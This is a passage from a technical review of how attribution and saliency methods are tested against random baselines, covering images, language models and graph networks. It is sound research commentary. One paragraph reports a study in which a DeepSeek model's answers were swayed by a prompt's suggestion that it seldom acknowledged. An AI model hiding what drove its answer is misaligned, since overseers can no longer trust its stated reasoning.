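Some arrangements of missing pixels disrupt a classifier more than others if it isn't retrained. For example, if a network recognises textures from 3 × 3 patches of a 224 × 224 pixel photograph, deleting a random 20% of the pixels leaves any given patch intact with probability 0.8⁹, or 13%. Deleting a single square with the same number of pixels leaves 79% of the patches intact. Deleting pixels in random order therefore makes the network's output drop quickly, and a map that highlights one compact region can score worse than a random order even if the region is the right one.

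Insertion tests favor compact regions over scattered pixels, the reverse of deletion tests. Restoring a random 20% of the pixels completes almost no patches, while restoring the same number in one square completes 19% of them. A network retrained on images with scattered holes can learn to compensate for them, which may be why Song and colleagues found compact holes more damaging after retraining.

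Two studies ran both tests on 200 images each. *AgroVisNet* (2026) explains a crop disease classifier, and *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) explains a hand sign classifier.

| Task and ranking | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Crop disease, Grad-CAM | 0.356 | 0.932 |
| Crop disease, Grad-CAM++ (a variant) | 0.340 | 0.925 |
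| Crop disease, random | 0.225 | 0.902 |
| Hand signs, Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |
| Hand signs, random | 0.211 | 0.605 |

On the leaves, both methods did worse than random on deletion and slightly better on insertion. *AgroVisNet* attributes the deletion result to leaves that fill most of the frame, so most of the diseased texture remains after a compact region is deleted. That explains why Grad-CAM gains little over random, but not why it does worse. If the evidence were spread evenly and only the amount removed mattered, every deletion order would score the same. But if the random control deletes scattered pixels, it disrupts texture across the whole leaf, which would explain why it lowers the model's score faster. The paper prefers insertion for such images, but insertion favors compact regions over scattered pixels, so a lead of 0.03 is weak evidence that the methods work. On the hand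 images, where the object is compact, Grad-CAM located the hand well enough to beat random on deletion too.

### The choice of fill

Picard, Boissin and colleagues compared eleven fills in *Back to the Baseline*. Some were single colours, such as black or the dataset's average colour. Others were random noise, shuffled pixels, local averages, or versions of the image with part of its frequency information scrambled. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and the methods' ranking on the deletion test changed greatly with the fill.

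The insertion rankings were more stable on the ResNet-50 they tested, but for a worrying reason. About 80% of the insertion score accumulated while the images were still far from the training data, measured by distance to the nearest training image in the network's own feature space. A method can therefore score well by quickly bringing images closer to the training data, whatever the fill. Most of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data.

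A linear model shows why the fill matters so much. If feature i has weight wᵢ, replacing its value xᵢ with a fill value rᵢ lowers the output by

wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ)

and the best deletion order sorts the features by this quantity. With a fill of zero, Picard and colleagues prove that gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all produce the best order. They also state that the plain gradient is best when the experimenter adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature, but this has the sign the wrong way round. The noise averages 0.5, so adding it to feature i raises the output by 0.5wᵢ on average. Starting with the largest weights makes the curve climb as fast as possible, which gives the gradient the worst possible score. The correction supports their broader argument, since the choice of fill alone can put a method at the bottom.

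For example, a model might add up the brightness of three pixels, where black is 0 and white is 1. One pixel is in a white cloud, one is in clear sky, and one is on a pale stripe across a dark wing. Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its surroundings, which darkens the stripe pixel but leaves the other two unchanged.

| Pixel | Brightness | Blurred value | Drop in output, black fill | Drop in output, blur fill |
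|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Sky | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Stripe | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Integrated Gradients with a black baseline scores each pixel by its distance from black, so it ranks the cloud first and the stripe last. With the blurred image as its baseline, it gives the stripe 0.4 and the others nothing. These are the areas under the deletion curve, averaged over ties, where lower is better:

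| Ranking | Black fill | Blur fill |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 1.07 | 2.33 |
| Integrated Gradients, blurred baseline | 1.30 | 2.07 |
| Random | 1.20 | 2.20 |

Each version ranks pixels in the best possible order when the fill matches its baseline, and does worse than a random order when it doesn't. Both sets of scores are correct, but one measures the effect of turning a pixel black and the other measures the effect of removing its contrast with its neighbours.

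Trained networks show similar reversals. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) tested explanations of four networks that classify defects on silicon wafers. For a Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into square tiles and relates them through attention, they used attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights across layers. They used Grad-CAM for the other three networks. When removed pixels were set to zero, the transformer had the lowest, and therefore best, deletion area, at 0.221. When they were blurred instead, its area rose to 0.693 and it dropped to third, while the network that had been third came first at 0.559. On a wafer map, zero means "no chip here", so setting pixels to zero removes a defect completely, whereas blurring a cluster of defects can leave enough of it for the classifier to recognise. The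 comparison changes both the network and the explanation method, so some of the reversal may reflect how much blur affects each network.

More realistic fills can put back the evidence that was deleted. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a faithful map will mark the snow. A generative model will fill the gap with more snow, so the output won't change and the map will look unfaithful. *Back to the Baseline* therefore proposes a fill that depends on the network but not on the photograph. An optimiser adjusts an image until the activations entering the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible, while keeping the mix of coarse and fine detail typical of real photographs. This fill removed more information than standard fills that made the image equally strange. That is a reasonable standard for a fill, but the paper doesn't use it to rank attribution methods,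 so it's unclear whether it would settle their order.

### Below random on generated photographs

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, provide one of the clearer recent cases of a method below random. They trained a detector of AI-generated product photographs and compared seventeen maps with a random one, by blurring the highlighted patches and measuring how far the detector's raw score fell. On 200 photographs that an AI tool had partly edited, twelve maps beat random. On 60 fully generated photographs, eight did, and two fell below it:

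| Map | Advantage over random | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, adapted to Vision Transformers | −0.042 | −0.077 to −0.011 |
| Blob in the centre of the image | −0.058 | −0.120 to −0.002 |

Kuturin and colleagues included the blob, which ignores the detector, as a control. If none of the seventeen maps differed from random, about 0.4 of them on average would fall below it at this level by chance, and the blob's interval almost touches zero. The direction of both results makes sense, though, because signs of generation are spread over the whole frame, and a random map that scatters its patches disturbs more of them than a compact blob does.

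The Grad-CAM result may again depend on the fill. On an earlier version of the detector, replacing the highlighted regions with an average colour instead of a blur reversed the sign of the advantage for a whole family of maps. Kuturin and colleagues didn't repeat that check on the final detector, so the Grad-CAM result is based only on blurring.

### Removing one group of pixels at a time

In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) sort the pixels by attribution score, divide them into ten equal groups, and replace one group at a time with the image's average colour, which avoids heavily damaging the image. For each pair of groups, they add the difference between the groups' total scores to a sum if removing the higher-scoring group has the larger effect, and subtract it otherwise. They then divide the result by the sum of all the differences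 to get a coefficient between −1 and 1, called SaCo.

Suppose three groups have total scores of 5, 3 and 1 and removal effects of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The groups scoring 5 and 3 are in the wrong order, so that pair contributes −2. The other two pairs contribute +4 and +2, so SaCo is 4/8 = 0.5. A random map has an expected SaCo of zero because each pair is as likely to be in the right order as the wrong one.

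The team tested ten methods on three Vision Transformers and three datasets. These are the averages on ImageNet, with the pixels divided into five, ten or twenty groups:

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-MM (attention and gradients) | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
| Transformer Attribution (LRP, attention and gradients) | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| ATTCAT (attention and gradients) | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.362 |
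| Partial LRP | 0.463 | 0.307 | 0.228 |
| Attention rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| Raw attention | 0.320 | 0.184 | 0.141 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.179 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.166 | 0.114 | 0.100 |
| Conservative LRP | 0.054 | 0.016 | −0.020 |
| LRP | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

LRP and Conservative LRP scored close to random throughout. Conservative LRP's −0.020 is the only score below zero, and it is too small to show a reversed ranking, especially since the same method scored above zero with fewer groups. The other methods' scores show that the test can detect a better ranking, so the near-random scores are evidence against LRP and Conservative LRP on these networks, at least with this fill.

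Wu and colleagues also ran the usual tests, which remove pixels cumulatively, and found that a random map sometimes beat Partial LRP, Transformer Attribution and ATTCAT. They concluded that the common metrics can't distinguish advanced methods from random ones. In one of their examples, removing the first 30% of pixels lowered the network's confidence by more than 0.9, whether the pixels were ordered by a good method or at random.

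Their random map had an advantage that they don't discuss. These transformers read an image in tiles of 16 × 16 pixels. Deleting a random 10% of the pixels damages about 26 pixels in every tile, while deleting pixels by an attention-based map removes whole tiles and leaves the others untouched. A random order of tiles would be a fairer comparison. The same effect could explain why Integrated Gradients, which tends to produce scattered maps, was the best method when the highest-scored pixels were removed first and the worst when the lowest-scored were. Scattered damage lowers the output quickly in either case, but a quick drop counts as a good result only when the highest-scored pixels are removed first.

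The common metrics are therefore more informative than Wu and colleagues suggest, since they depend strongly on how a map arranges its pixels. But this hardly helps a user who wants to know whether the map highlights the right pixels.

### Whether the metrics agree

Tomsett and colleagues examined the metrics themselves in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020). Kuturin and colleagues cite this paper as a reason to distrust rankings of methods. Later studies checked how much the rankings depend on the test's settings.

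Duan, Li and colleagues, in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024), ranked eight methods in 26 combinations of network, dataset and removal order. They counted two rankings as strongly consistent if their correlation was above 0.8:

| What changed | Strongly consistent comparisons |
|---|---|
| The network | 2 of 18 |
| The dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Removing the least important pixels first instead of the most important | 0 of 9 |

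Guided Backpropagation did very well on one network trained on ImageNet but was third from last on the same design trained on photographs of food. Rankings from different stages of a single training run were nearly identical, so random variation in training is not the main cause of such differences. ROAD produced no strong correlations among the four combinations tested, although its smoother fill had made the two removal orders agree in earlier work.

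Different rankings for different networks don't show that the test is broken, because a method can be faithful to one network and unfaithful to another. Reversing the removal order is a better check on the test because the network, images and maps stay the same, although one order mainly tests the top of each map's ranking and the other the bottom. Duan and colleagues combine all the results into one leaderboard, with gradient × input first and deconvolution last. An average over many networks is of limited use to someone who has to explain one of them. The leaderboard also can't show which methods are better than chance, because it compares eight methods but no random ranking.

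In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues tested nine real methods and three dummy methods on fourteen metrics, six of which measure faithfulness. The dummies were a random map, the Sobel edge filter and a blob in the centre of the image. No faithfulness metric consistently ranked all three dummies badly across the networks and datasets. Pixel flipping ranked the random map well on ResNet-50, and another metric ranked the central blob first on one dataset and last on another.

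A good rank for the blob or the edge filter is weak evidence against a metric, because photographers tend to put the subject in the centre and networks do use edges. A good rank for the random map is stronger evidence, because neither reason applies to it. Stassin and colleagues also observe that gradient-based methods, which produce sparse, finely scattered maps, usually outperform the others on these tests. They advise comparing only methods whose maps look alike, which fits the explanation that scattered removals do more damage.

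They also repeated the faithfulness tests with four fills. The rankings under different fills had correlations above 0.85 for a metric that removes square patches, but some of the correlations were below 0.2 for pixel flipping.

### Vision-language models

Researchers now apply the same tests to models that give written answers to questions about images. These models output text instead of one class probability, so researchers measure how likely the model is to produce its original response as parts of the input are removed. *Saliency-R1* (2026) does this for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, after removing 5%, 15% and 30% of the image. On a set of image captions, its maps had a deletion score 5.46% lower than the next best method with 5% of the image removed, and 2.57% lower with 30% removed. Outperforming other methods doesn't show that the maps outperform a random order, which has often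 been hard to beat for image classifiers.

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) explains complete responses from the newer Qwen3-VL, including the reasoning before the answer. One version of its test removes only parts of the image, and another also removes words from the prompt. Fixing the response in advance makes the comparison between methods fair, but the model still has to score that response from inputs with parts missing, so the problems with fill and arrangement remain.

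*Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to produce maps that score well on a smooth approximation of the deletion and insertion tests. This makes low scores unlikely, but high scores are no longer independent evidence of faithfulness. If greying out certain pixels confuses the classifier because the result looks strange, the training will reward maps that highlight those pixels.

### When a low score counts against the method

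A below-random score is evidence against an attribution method if it stays below random when the test is changed in ways that shouldn't matter. The simplest such change is to use the method's own baseline as the fill. In the cloud example, this turns a below-random score into the best possible one, so the low score came from the mismatch between fill and baseline. The change makes no difference for Integrated Gradients on the earlier fraud check, where the fill already equals the baseline and the score is low because two fields cancel each other.

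Another check compares the attribution map with a random map of the same shape instead of with scattered random pixels. An experimenter could use the map from a different photograph, or a mirror image of the original map, which keeps the sizes of the highlighted regions but breaks their connection to the evidence. A map that scores worse than even these controls highlights the wrong places.

Running both deletion and insertion tests also helps check for a fully reversed ranking, which does badly on both. Grad-CAM's split result on the crop photographs therefore doesn't indicate a reversed ranking. The compact shape of its maps is a more likely cause, although features that matter only in combination can also produce a split.

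These checks mean little if the model's output barely responds to the image. Kuturin and colleagues' earlier detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no map beat random on it. Most of the same maps beat random on the final detector, so the first result was due to the detector, not the maps. An unresponsive detector can't explain Grad-CAM's below-random score on generated photographs, because eight other maps beat random on the same images. Repeating the test with another fill and with random maps of the same shape would show whether Grad-CAM is at fault.

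## Tests on words and tokens in language models

An experimenter can delete a word from a text but must replace a removed pixel with some colour. The shortened text is still unlike most of what a language model was trained on, and, as with images, the results depend on the removal method. In the largest recent comparison, attention weights usually scored better than a random choice of words, while gradients did so only about half the time.

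### The dispute over attention

By 2019 many researchers were treating attention weights as evidence of which words a model relied on. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared the weights with two other measures of importance: the gradient, and the change in output when one word is removed. The weights often correlated only weakly with either measure, although the two measures agreed well with each other. They then changed the attention weights inside trained models, first by shuffling them and then by searching for the most different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They found such weights easily and concluded that attention does not provide meaningful explanations.

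Only the comparison with the effects of removing words resembles a faithfulness test. The altered weights show that a model could have reached the same output in another way. If a film review calls the acting superb three times, a model could put its weight on any of the three uses of the word, but a map of the weights it used would still be correct.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations and disputed the rest. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text and disconnected them from the layers that compute them, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore tried to train one, using the loss

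loss = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

The first term of the training loss penalises predictions ŷₐ that differ from the original model's predictions ŷ_b, and the second rewards attention weights αₐ that differ from the original weights α_b. On IMDb film reviews, this training produced a model whose predicted probabilities differed from the original's by only 0.014 on average, while its attention weights differed by 0.405 on a scale with a maximum of about 0.693.

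They also gave each set of weights to a simpler network that looks at every word without its context. These are its F1 scores, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect:

| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes records | Anemia records | Film review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Original attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
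| Adversarially trained attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights clearly contain information about which words are useful for the task. Like a good ROAR score, this reflects the data as much as the model, and it doesn't show that removing a heavily weighted word would change the original model's output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that attention hardly mattered on some datasets. When they made the weights equal and retrained, the F1 score on a news dataset fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped both of their news datasets because a model that doesn't need attention is a poor test of whether attention explains it.

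*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) compared attention with random choice. The test set one attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and checked whether the model's decision changed. In models that attend to whole sentences, zeroing the highest weight changed the decision for 9% to 14% of documents, depending on the dataset. Zeroing a random sentence's weight changed it for about 2% to 5%. Attention did better than random choice, but for at least 84% of documents neither change affected the decision.

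Serrano and Smith then removed items one by one until the model's decision changed. Removing items in order of attention weight often took fewer removals than a random order, but ranking them by the gradient with respect to each attention weight usually took fewer still. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention step, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models trained without that mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. This supports the explanation that the high weights fell on positions whose content had come from other words.

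Ranking attention weights by the product of each weight and its gradient was often the most efficient method. This is because the product of a weight αᵢ and its gradient ∂f/∂αᵢ is a first-order estimate of how much the output f would fall if αᵢ were set to zero, which is the removal the test carries out. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) presents the efficiency of this ranking as Serrano and Smith's main result, and counts Wiegreffe and Pinter's paper as evidence that attention can explain a model in certain cases.

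### Text from another domain

Scaled attention also did best in a larger comparison. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained the language model BERT on one of six collections of reviews, then tested explanations on new reviews from the same collection and from two others. They expected explanations to be less faithful on unfamiliar text. They measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency relative to a blank input, and reversed sufficiency so that higher scores are better for both.

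Many scores rose on unfamiliar text. For a model trained on Yelp reviews, the comprehensiveness of DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference input, was 0.16 on other Yelp reviews, 0.21 on short film reviews and 0.23 on long ones. Randomly chosen words scored 0.12, 0.17 and 0.19 on the same texts. DeepLIFT scored 0.04 above random each time, so its scores rose only because removing words changed the model's predictions more on unfamiliar text.

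With 18 pairings of training and test data and two measures, each method has 36 chances to beat random. These counts use the published scores, which have two decimal places:

| Method | Above random | Equal | Below random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention × its gradient | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 35 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 33 | 3 | 0 |
| Attention | 29 | 4 | 3 |
| DeepLIFT | 23 | 1 | 12 |

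DeepLIFT scored below random in a third of the comparisons on both familiar text (4 of 12) and unfamiliar text (8 of 24), so unfamiliar text cannot explain its results. Attention's three scores below random, by contrast, all occurred on unfamiliar text, for models trained on reviews of musical instruments. All 15 scores below random come from models trained on Amazon reviews. These models had to choose between three labels instead of two and made more mistakes, which can make good and bad rankings hard to tell apart. However, scaled attention beat random by a wide margin on the same models, so the tests could still detect a good ranking, and DeepLIFT itself is the more likely cause of its low scores.

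Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend using an attribution method on unfamiliar text only if it scores above random there.

### Win rates for seven language models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, build the comparison with random into the test. They keep the 20% of tokens with the highest attribution scores, apply a removal operator to the other 80%, and calculate how much of the model's original score survives:

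NSR(r) = [s(xᵣ) − s(∅)] / [s(x) − s(∅)]

s(x) is the score for the full text, s(xᵣ) is the score when only the explanation r is intact, and s(∅) is the score for an empty text. Suppose a model's score for "positive" is 0.78 on "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", 0.50 on an empty text, and 0.72 on the words "gorgeous seductive" alone. The explanation retains (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the signal.

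They then repeat the calculation for 50 random sets with the same number of tokens to find the explanation's win rate. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random sets that score at least as high) / 51

An explanation that beats 46 of the 50 sets of random words has a win rate of 92% and a p-value of 5/51, or about 0.10. A raw retention score would not show how easily random words can match it. The paper also demonstrates this weakness in ERASER's verdicts.

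Basu and Chakraborty tested two attribution methods, gradients and attention weights averaged over all layers. Both require access to a model's internals, so all seven models are open, from GPT-2 to versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek and LFM2 with up to 8 billion parameters. The four English tasks were judging the sentiment of single sentences (SST-2) and of full film reviews (IMDB), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI), and sorting news articles by topic (AG News). This gave 56 configurations of model, task and method, with up to 500 texts in each.

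When the operator was deletion, 18 of the 56 average win rates were below 50%. *ICE* calls these configurations "anti-faithful" and warns that such explanations actively mislead users. Their distribution is less dramatic:

| Average win rate | Attention | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 0 | 2 |
| 40% to 45% | 1 | 6 |
| 45% to 50% | 3 | 6 |
| 50% to 60% | 8 | 7 |
| Above 60% | 16 | 7 |

If every ranking were random, about half of the 56 averages would be below 50%, but only 18 were. Attention did much better than chance. The gradient was below 50% in exactly half of its configurations, but its win rates ranged from 29.5% to 97.2%, a much wider range than random rankings would produce, so it was informative for some models and tasks and misleading for others. Ten of its 14 results below 50% were on single sentences and news articles.

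### How many results are reliably below random

The p-value only tests whether an explanation is better than random, so it can't be used to answer this question. An explanation that scores worse than all 50 random sets gets a p-value of 1.

Even for positive results, the test is stricter than it looks, because the paper corrects for testing many texts at once and the p-value can't go below 1/51 with 50 random sets or 1/101 with 100. If the correction covers 500 texts, no text can pass with 100 random sets unless at least 50 do. This is consistent with a separate experiment on BERT, where 17 of 20 combinations of method and dataset had no significant texts and the other three had at least 11%. A rate of zero in that experiment therefore doesn't mean that an explanation was no better than random.

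Basu and Chakraborty publish confidence intervals for five win rates, none of them among the 18. The widest extends 5.5 points either side of the average, which is more than 500 independent texts should give, so it makes a cautious standard. By that standard, nine of the 18 are below random: eight for the gradient and one for attention. Allowing for the fact that there were 56 chances to find a low result widens the margin to about nine points. Three configurations remain, all for the gradient:

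- GPT-2 on e-SNLI (29.5%)
- DeepSeek on AG News (39.1%)
- DeepSeek on SST-2 (40.5%), which only just qualifies

The GPT-2 result depends on the wording of the prompt. In a separate experiment with three prompts for e-SNLI, the gradient's win rates were 14.7%, 24.0% and 68.6%. GPT-2 chose the right label 31% to 34% of the time, no better than guessing among three labels, so there was little reasoning about the two sentences for attribution methods to explain.

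The retention score can also be misleading when a model gives a label a higher probability for an empty text than for the real one, such as 0.9 compared with 0.8. The denominator of the formula is then negative, so keeping words that support the label lowers the score. A ranking that correctly put those words first would score worse than a random one.

Win rates for GPT-2 on French reviews are also very low, but they conflict with other figures in the same paper. In the main results for other languages, attention has a win rate of 15.8%, with an interval from 11.2% to 20.4%. In an experiment that varies the share of tokens kept, its win rate is 49.0% for the same model, language and share. The gradient's win rates differ in the same way, at 14.8% and 49.6%. *ICE* doesn't explain the difference. The lower pair would mean a severely reversed ranking and the higher pair would mean chance performance,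 so neither can be relied on until someone repeats the experiment.

The wider pattern across languages doesn't depend on that one model. Attention scored below 50% in 12 of 41 configurations in the six other languages, compared with 4 of 28 in English. In German, it scored below 50% for five of the seven models. However, most of these scores were within a few points of 50%.

### Why gradients favour function words

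Basu and Chakraborty trace many of the low gradient scores to function words at the start of a sentence. In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the gradient ranked "a" first. Keeping 20% of these five words means keeping one. A method that keeps "a" loses when the random choice is one of the three adjectives, and also when it is "a", because ties count as losses. It can win only against "movie", so its win rate can't exceed 20%. A preference for uninformative words therefore puts a method below random.

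The architecture is a likely reason for the preference. In these models each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so the first word feeds into the processing of every later word. A tiny change to its representation can reach the output along many paths, and the gradient adds up their effects. The test instead measures how much of the prediction remains when "a" is almost the only word left.

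*ICE* illustrates the pattern with four short phrases, each with a win rate of 0%. They were chosen to show the failure, so they can't be used to estimate how often it happens. In a five-word phrase, even a random choice would pick the least useful word one time in five.

In the e-SNLI dataset, people marked the words that justify each label. For three models, Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation (less than 0.04 in either direction) between an explanation's overlap with those words and its win rate.

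### Deleting, replacing and masking

The second operator in *ICE* replaces the unwanted 80% of tokens with tokens from other texts in the same dataset. The text keeps its length, and a list of banned words is meant to stop the replacements from giving away the label. The list contained no topic words for AG News, but such words were rare among the replacements, so they probably had little effect.

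The operators differed most for attention in Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, which had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. The gradient scored 83.7% and 83.4% on the same model and task, so the replacements had not made the model unresponsive. Something about the tokens ranked highest by attention made them work well on their own but badly among unrelated words.

That case is unusual: the median difference across the 28 attention configurations was about three points, and only four differences exceeded ten. The next largest were 23 and 21 points, both for full film reviews, where replacement gave the higher win rate. Deleting 80% of a long review leaves disconnected words, which may hide the value of a good selection. Switching operators moved five of the 28 win rates across 55%, the minimum *ICE* counts as evidence of faithfulness.

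All four attention results below 50% with deletion were also below 50% with replacement. Three were within five points of 50% in both tests. The fourth, GPT-2 on film reviews, scored 44.0% with deletion and 38.3% with replacement. Low scores in both tests are better evidence of a misleading ranking than a low score in only one.

Masking, which replaces tokens with the same placeholder but keeps their positions, produced much lower win rates than deletion. On 100 sentences with GPT-2, attention's win rate was 59.8% with deletion but about 13% with masking, and the gradient's fell from 52.8% to about 22%. Basu and Chakraborty attribute this to degenerate outputs and don't use masking for their main results. GPT-2 wasn't trained on text full of placeholders, so the masking scores are weak evidence of how it handles ordinary sentences.

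However, degenerate outputs alone would push the win rate towards 50%, because they affect random selections too. Win rates this low suggest that selecting tokens by attention or gradients produces masked text that is especially hard for the model to handle. These methods might, for example, select neighbouring words, leaving long runs of placeholders that a random selection would break up. Comparing each selection with a random one of the same shape would test this, as it would for images.

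### Keeping the same amount of text

Some tests give random scores an advantage because they let different methods keep different amounts of text. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found this problem in two tests that treat each attribution score as a probability. A token with a score of 0.9 keeps its representation 90% of the time, and otherwise the test sets it to zero. On IMDb reviews, random scores kept 80 tokens on average, while Integrated Gradients kept 18 and attention kept 17. Random scores beat six of the seven attribution methods on sufficiency, largely because the model received more of the text.

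Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power a, chosen so that

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢᵃ = π

where m is the number of tokens and π is the share of tokens to keep. Squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, for instance, lowers their mean from 0.50 to 0.36 without changing their order. They vary π from 0.05 to 0.95 and measure the area under the resulting curve.

They tested eight methods, including one of their own, on five datasets with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. When the amount of text was controlled for, the methods beat the random baseline on sufficiency in all 80 comparisons. On comprehensiveness, the random baseline won 33 of the 80, including 15 of the 16 on SST-2.

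The two measures use the same scores. Keeping the high-scoring words preserved the output better than keeping random ones, so the attributions can't simply be uninformative. But removing the high-scoring words often changed the output less than removing random ones did. Redundancy could explain part of this, since a sentence with two positive adjectives remains positive without one of them, but it can't explain why removing random words changed the output more.

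The way the test removes words may be responsible. Huang and Chan also deleted words outright, in order of their scores, and recorded how often the model's answer changed. In this test, attention scored better than random on SST-2 for both models (0.331 against 0.287, and 0.355 against 0.290), although it had scored worse than random on comprehensiveness with the same sentences. Attention scored better than random in all 12 of these ordered tests, six for deletion and six for insertion. Integrated Gradients still scored worse than random on three of the six deletion tests.

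On SST-2, the methods beat random only when the test kept more than about half of the text, so they showed no advantage when it kept only the top few words. Huang and Chan aren't sure whether the models need that much context or the methods rank the top words incorrectly.

A larger Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave similar results. All seven methods tested on it beat random on average for sufficiency, but three scored slightly worse than random for comprehensiveness.

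### Following influence through generated text

Attribution becomes harder when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The usual approach scores the prompt's direct influence on the words of the answer and ignores the reasoning. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, call this row attribution and propose CAGE, a method that follows influence through the reasoning steps.

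CAGE applies an existing attribution method to every generated sentence, discards negative scores, and scales the rest so that the influences on each sentence add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has two sentences, P and Q, and the model writes one reasoning step before its answer:

| Influence on | From P | From Q | From the reasoning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Answer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

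Row attribution gives P 0.1 and Q 0.3, so Q looks more important. CAGE adds the influence that passes through the reasoning step. P's total is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 and Q's is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42, which reverses the order. For longer texts, one matrix formula adds up all the paths:

Y = A(I − A)⁻¹

where A holds the direct influences, Y the total influences and I is the identity matrix.

Walker and Ewetz deleted prompt sentences in order of their attribution scores and measured how quickly the probability of the original response fell. CAGE beat row attribution in all 80 comparisons in the main results, which covered five underlying attribution methods, three datasets and models from the Llama and Qwen families. The average improvement was 11% on the fact-retrieval and question-answering datasets and 16% on the mathematics problems. The comparisons reuse the same texts and two closely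 related measures, so they aren't independent, but such a consistent advantage would be very unlikely if neither ranking carried any information.

The test doesn't establish that either ranking beats random, because both could in principle score below random. It also suits some of the methods that supply the scores unusually well. The test replaces sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, as do two of the five methods, and Integrated Gradients uses the same token as its baseline. Matching the method to the removal operator is reasonable, but an operator that none of these methods uses would be a harder check.

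### Scores for changes at individual tokens

Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) checked Integrated Gradients against removal effects more directly in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*. They gave two models, Gemma-4-E4B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, stories about ethical disputes. Some prompts also suggested that the story's author was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, but the model openly acknowledged it in only 113 of 500 responses.

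To locate the suggestion's influence, Im and colleagues trained a small network that edits the model's internal state at each token, halfway through the layers. The edits make the model respond as if someone had added the suggestion to the prompt or removed it. Integrated Gradients then scores each edit by how much it contributes to the change in response. The removal test sets one edit to zero and measures how much worse the model imitates its response to the changed prompt.

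For each response, Integrated Gradients scores for ten edits were compared with the effects of removing those edits. The median rank correlation was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek, where random scores would average zero. Much of this could reflect the size of the edits, since larger edits tend to have larger effects. But size alone gave correlations of only 0.36 and 0.53, so Integrated Gradients added some information.

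Several features of the experiment favour a high correlation. Five of the ten edits had the largest scores and the other five were random, so the method mostly had to separate strong edits from ordinary ones, which is easier than ordering all of them. Setting an edit to zero also matches the Integrated Gradients baseline. The scores describe edits to the model's internal state, not the words of the prompt. For DeepSeek, those edits reproduced just under half of the suggestion's effect on the output probabilities.

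Tokens with little meaning of their own often received high scores. In Gemma's responses, 29.5% of four-space indentations scored in the top 5%, about six times the share expected by chance. Im and colleagues tested these positions by copying internal states between runs of the original model with and without the suggestion. The copied states at filler tokens and the closing question carried a substantial part of the suggestion's influence.

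A high score on a space or a comma is not always a mistake, because by the middle layers that position can hold information from elsewhere in the text, and changing that information can change the answer. Deleting the comma from the prompt is a different intervention, and a score that correctly predicts the effect of one may not predict the effect of the other.

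## Tests on explanations of graph neural networks

Experimenters test an explanation of a graph neural network by removing edges or nodes from a graph. Unlike removing pixels from an image, this needs no fill colour, but it can change how the network weights the remaining edges. If the network was trained on whole molecules, its training data may also not have included fragments. Explanations beat random subgraphs in most published comparisons, but there are many exceptions, and a few are severe.

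A graph neural network starts with a list of numbers for each node, which might encode the chemical element of an atom. In each layer, every node collects its neighbours' lists, combines them and updates its own:

h_v ← update(h_v, aggregate{h_u : u is a neighbour of v})

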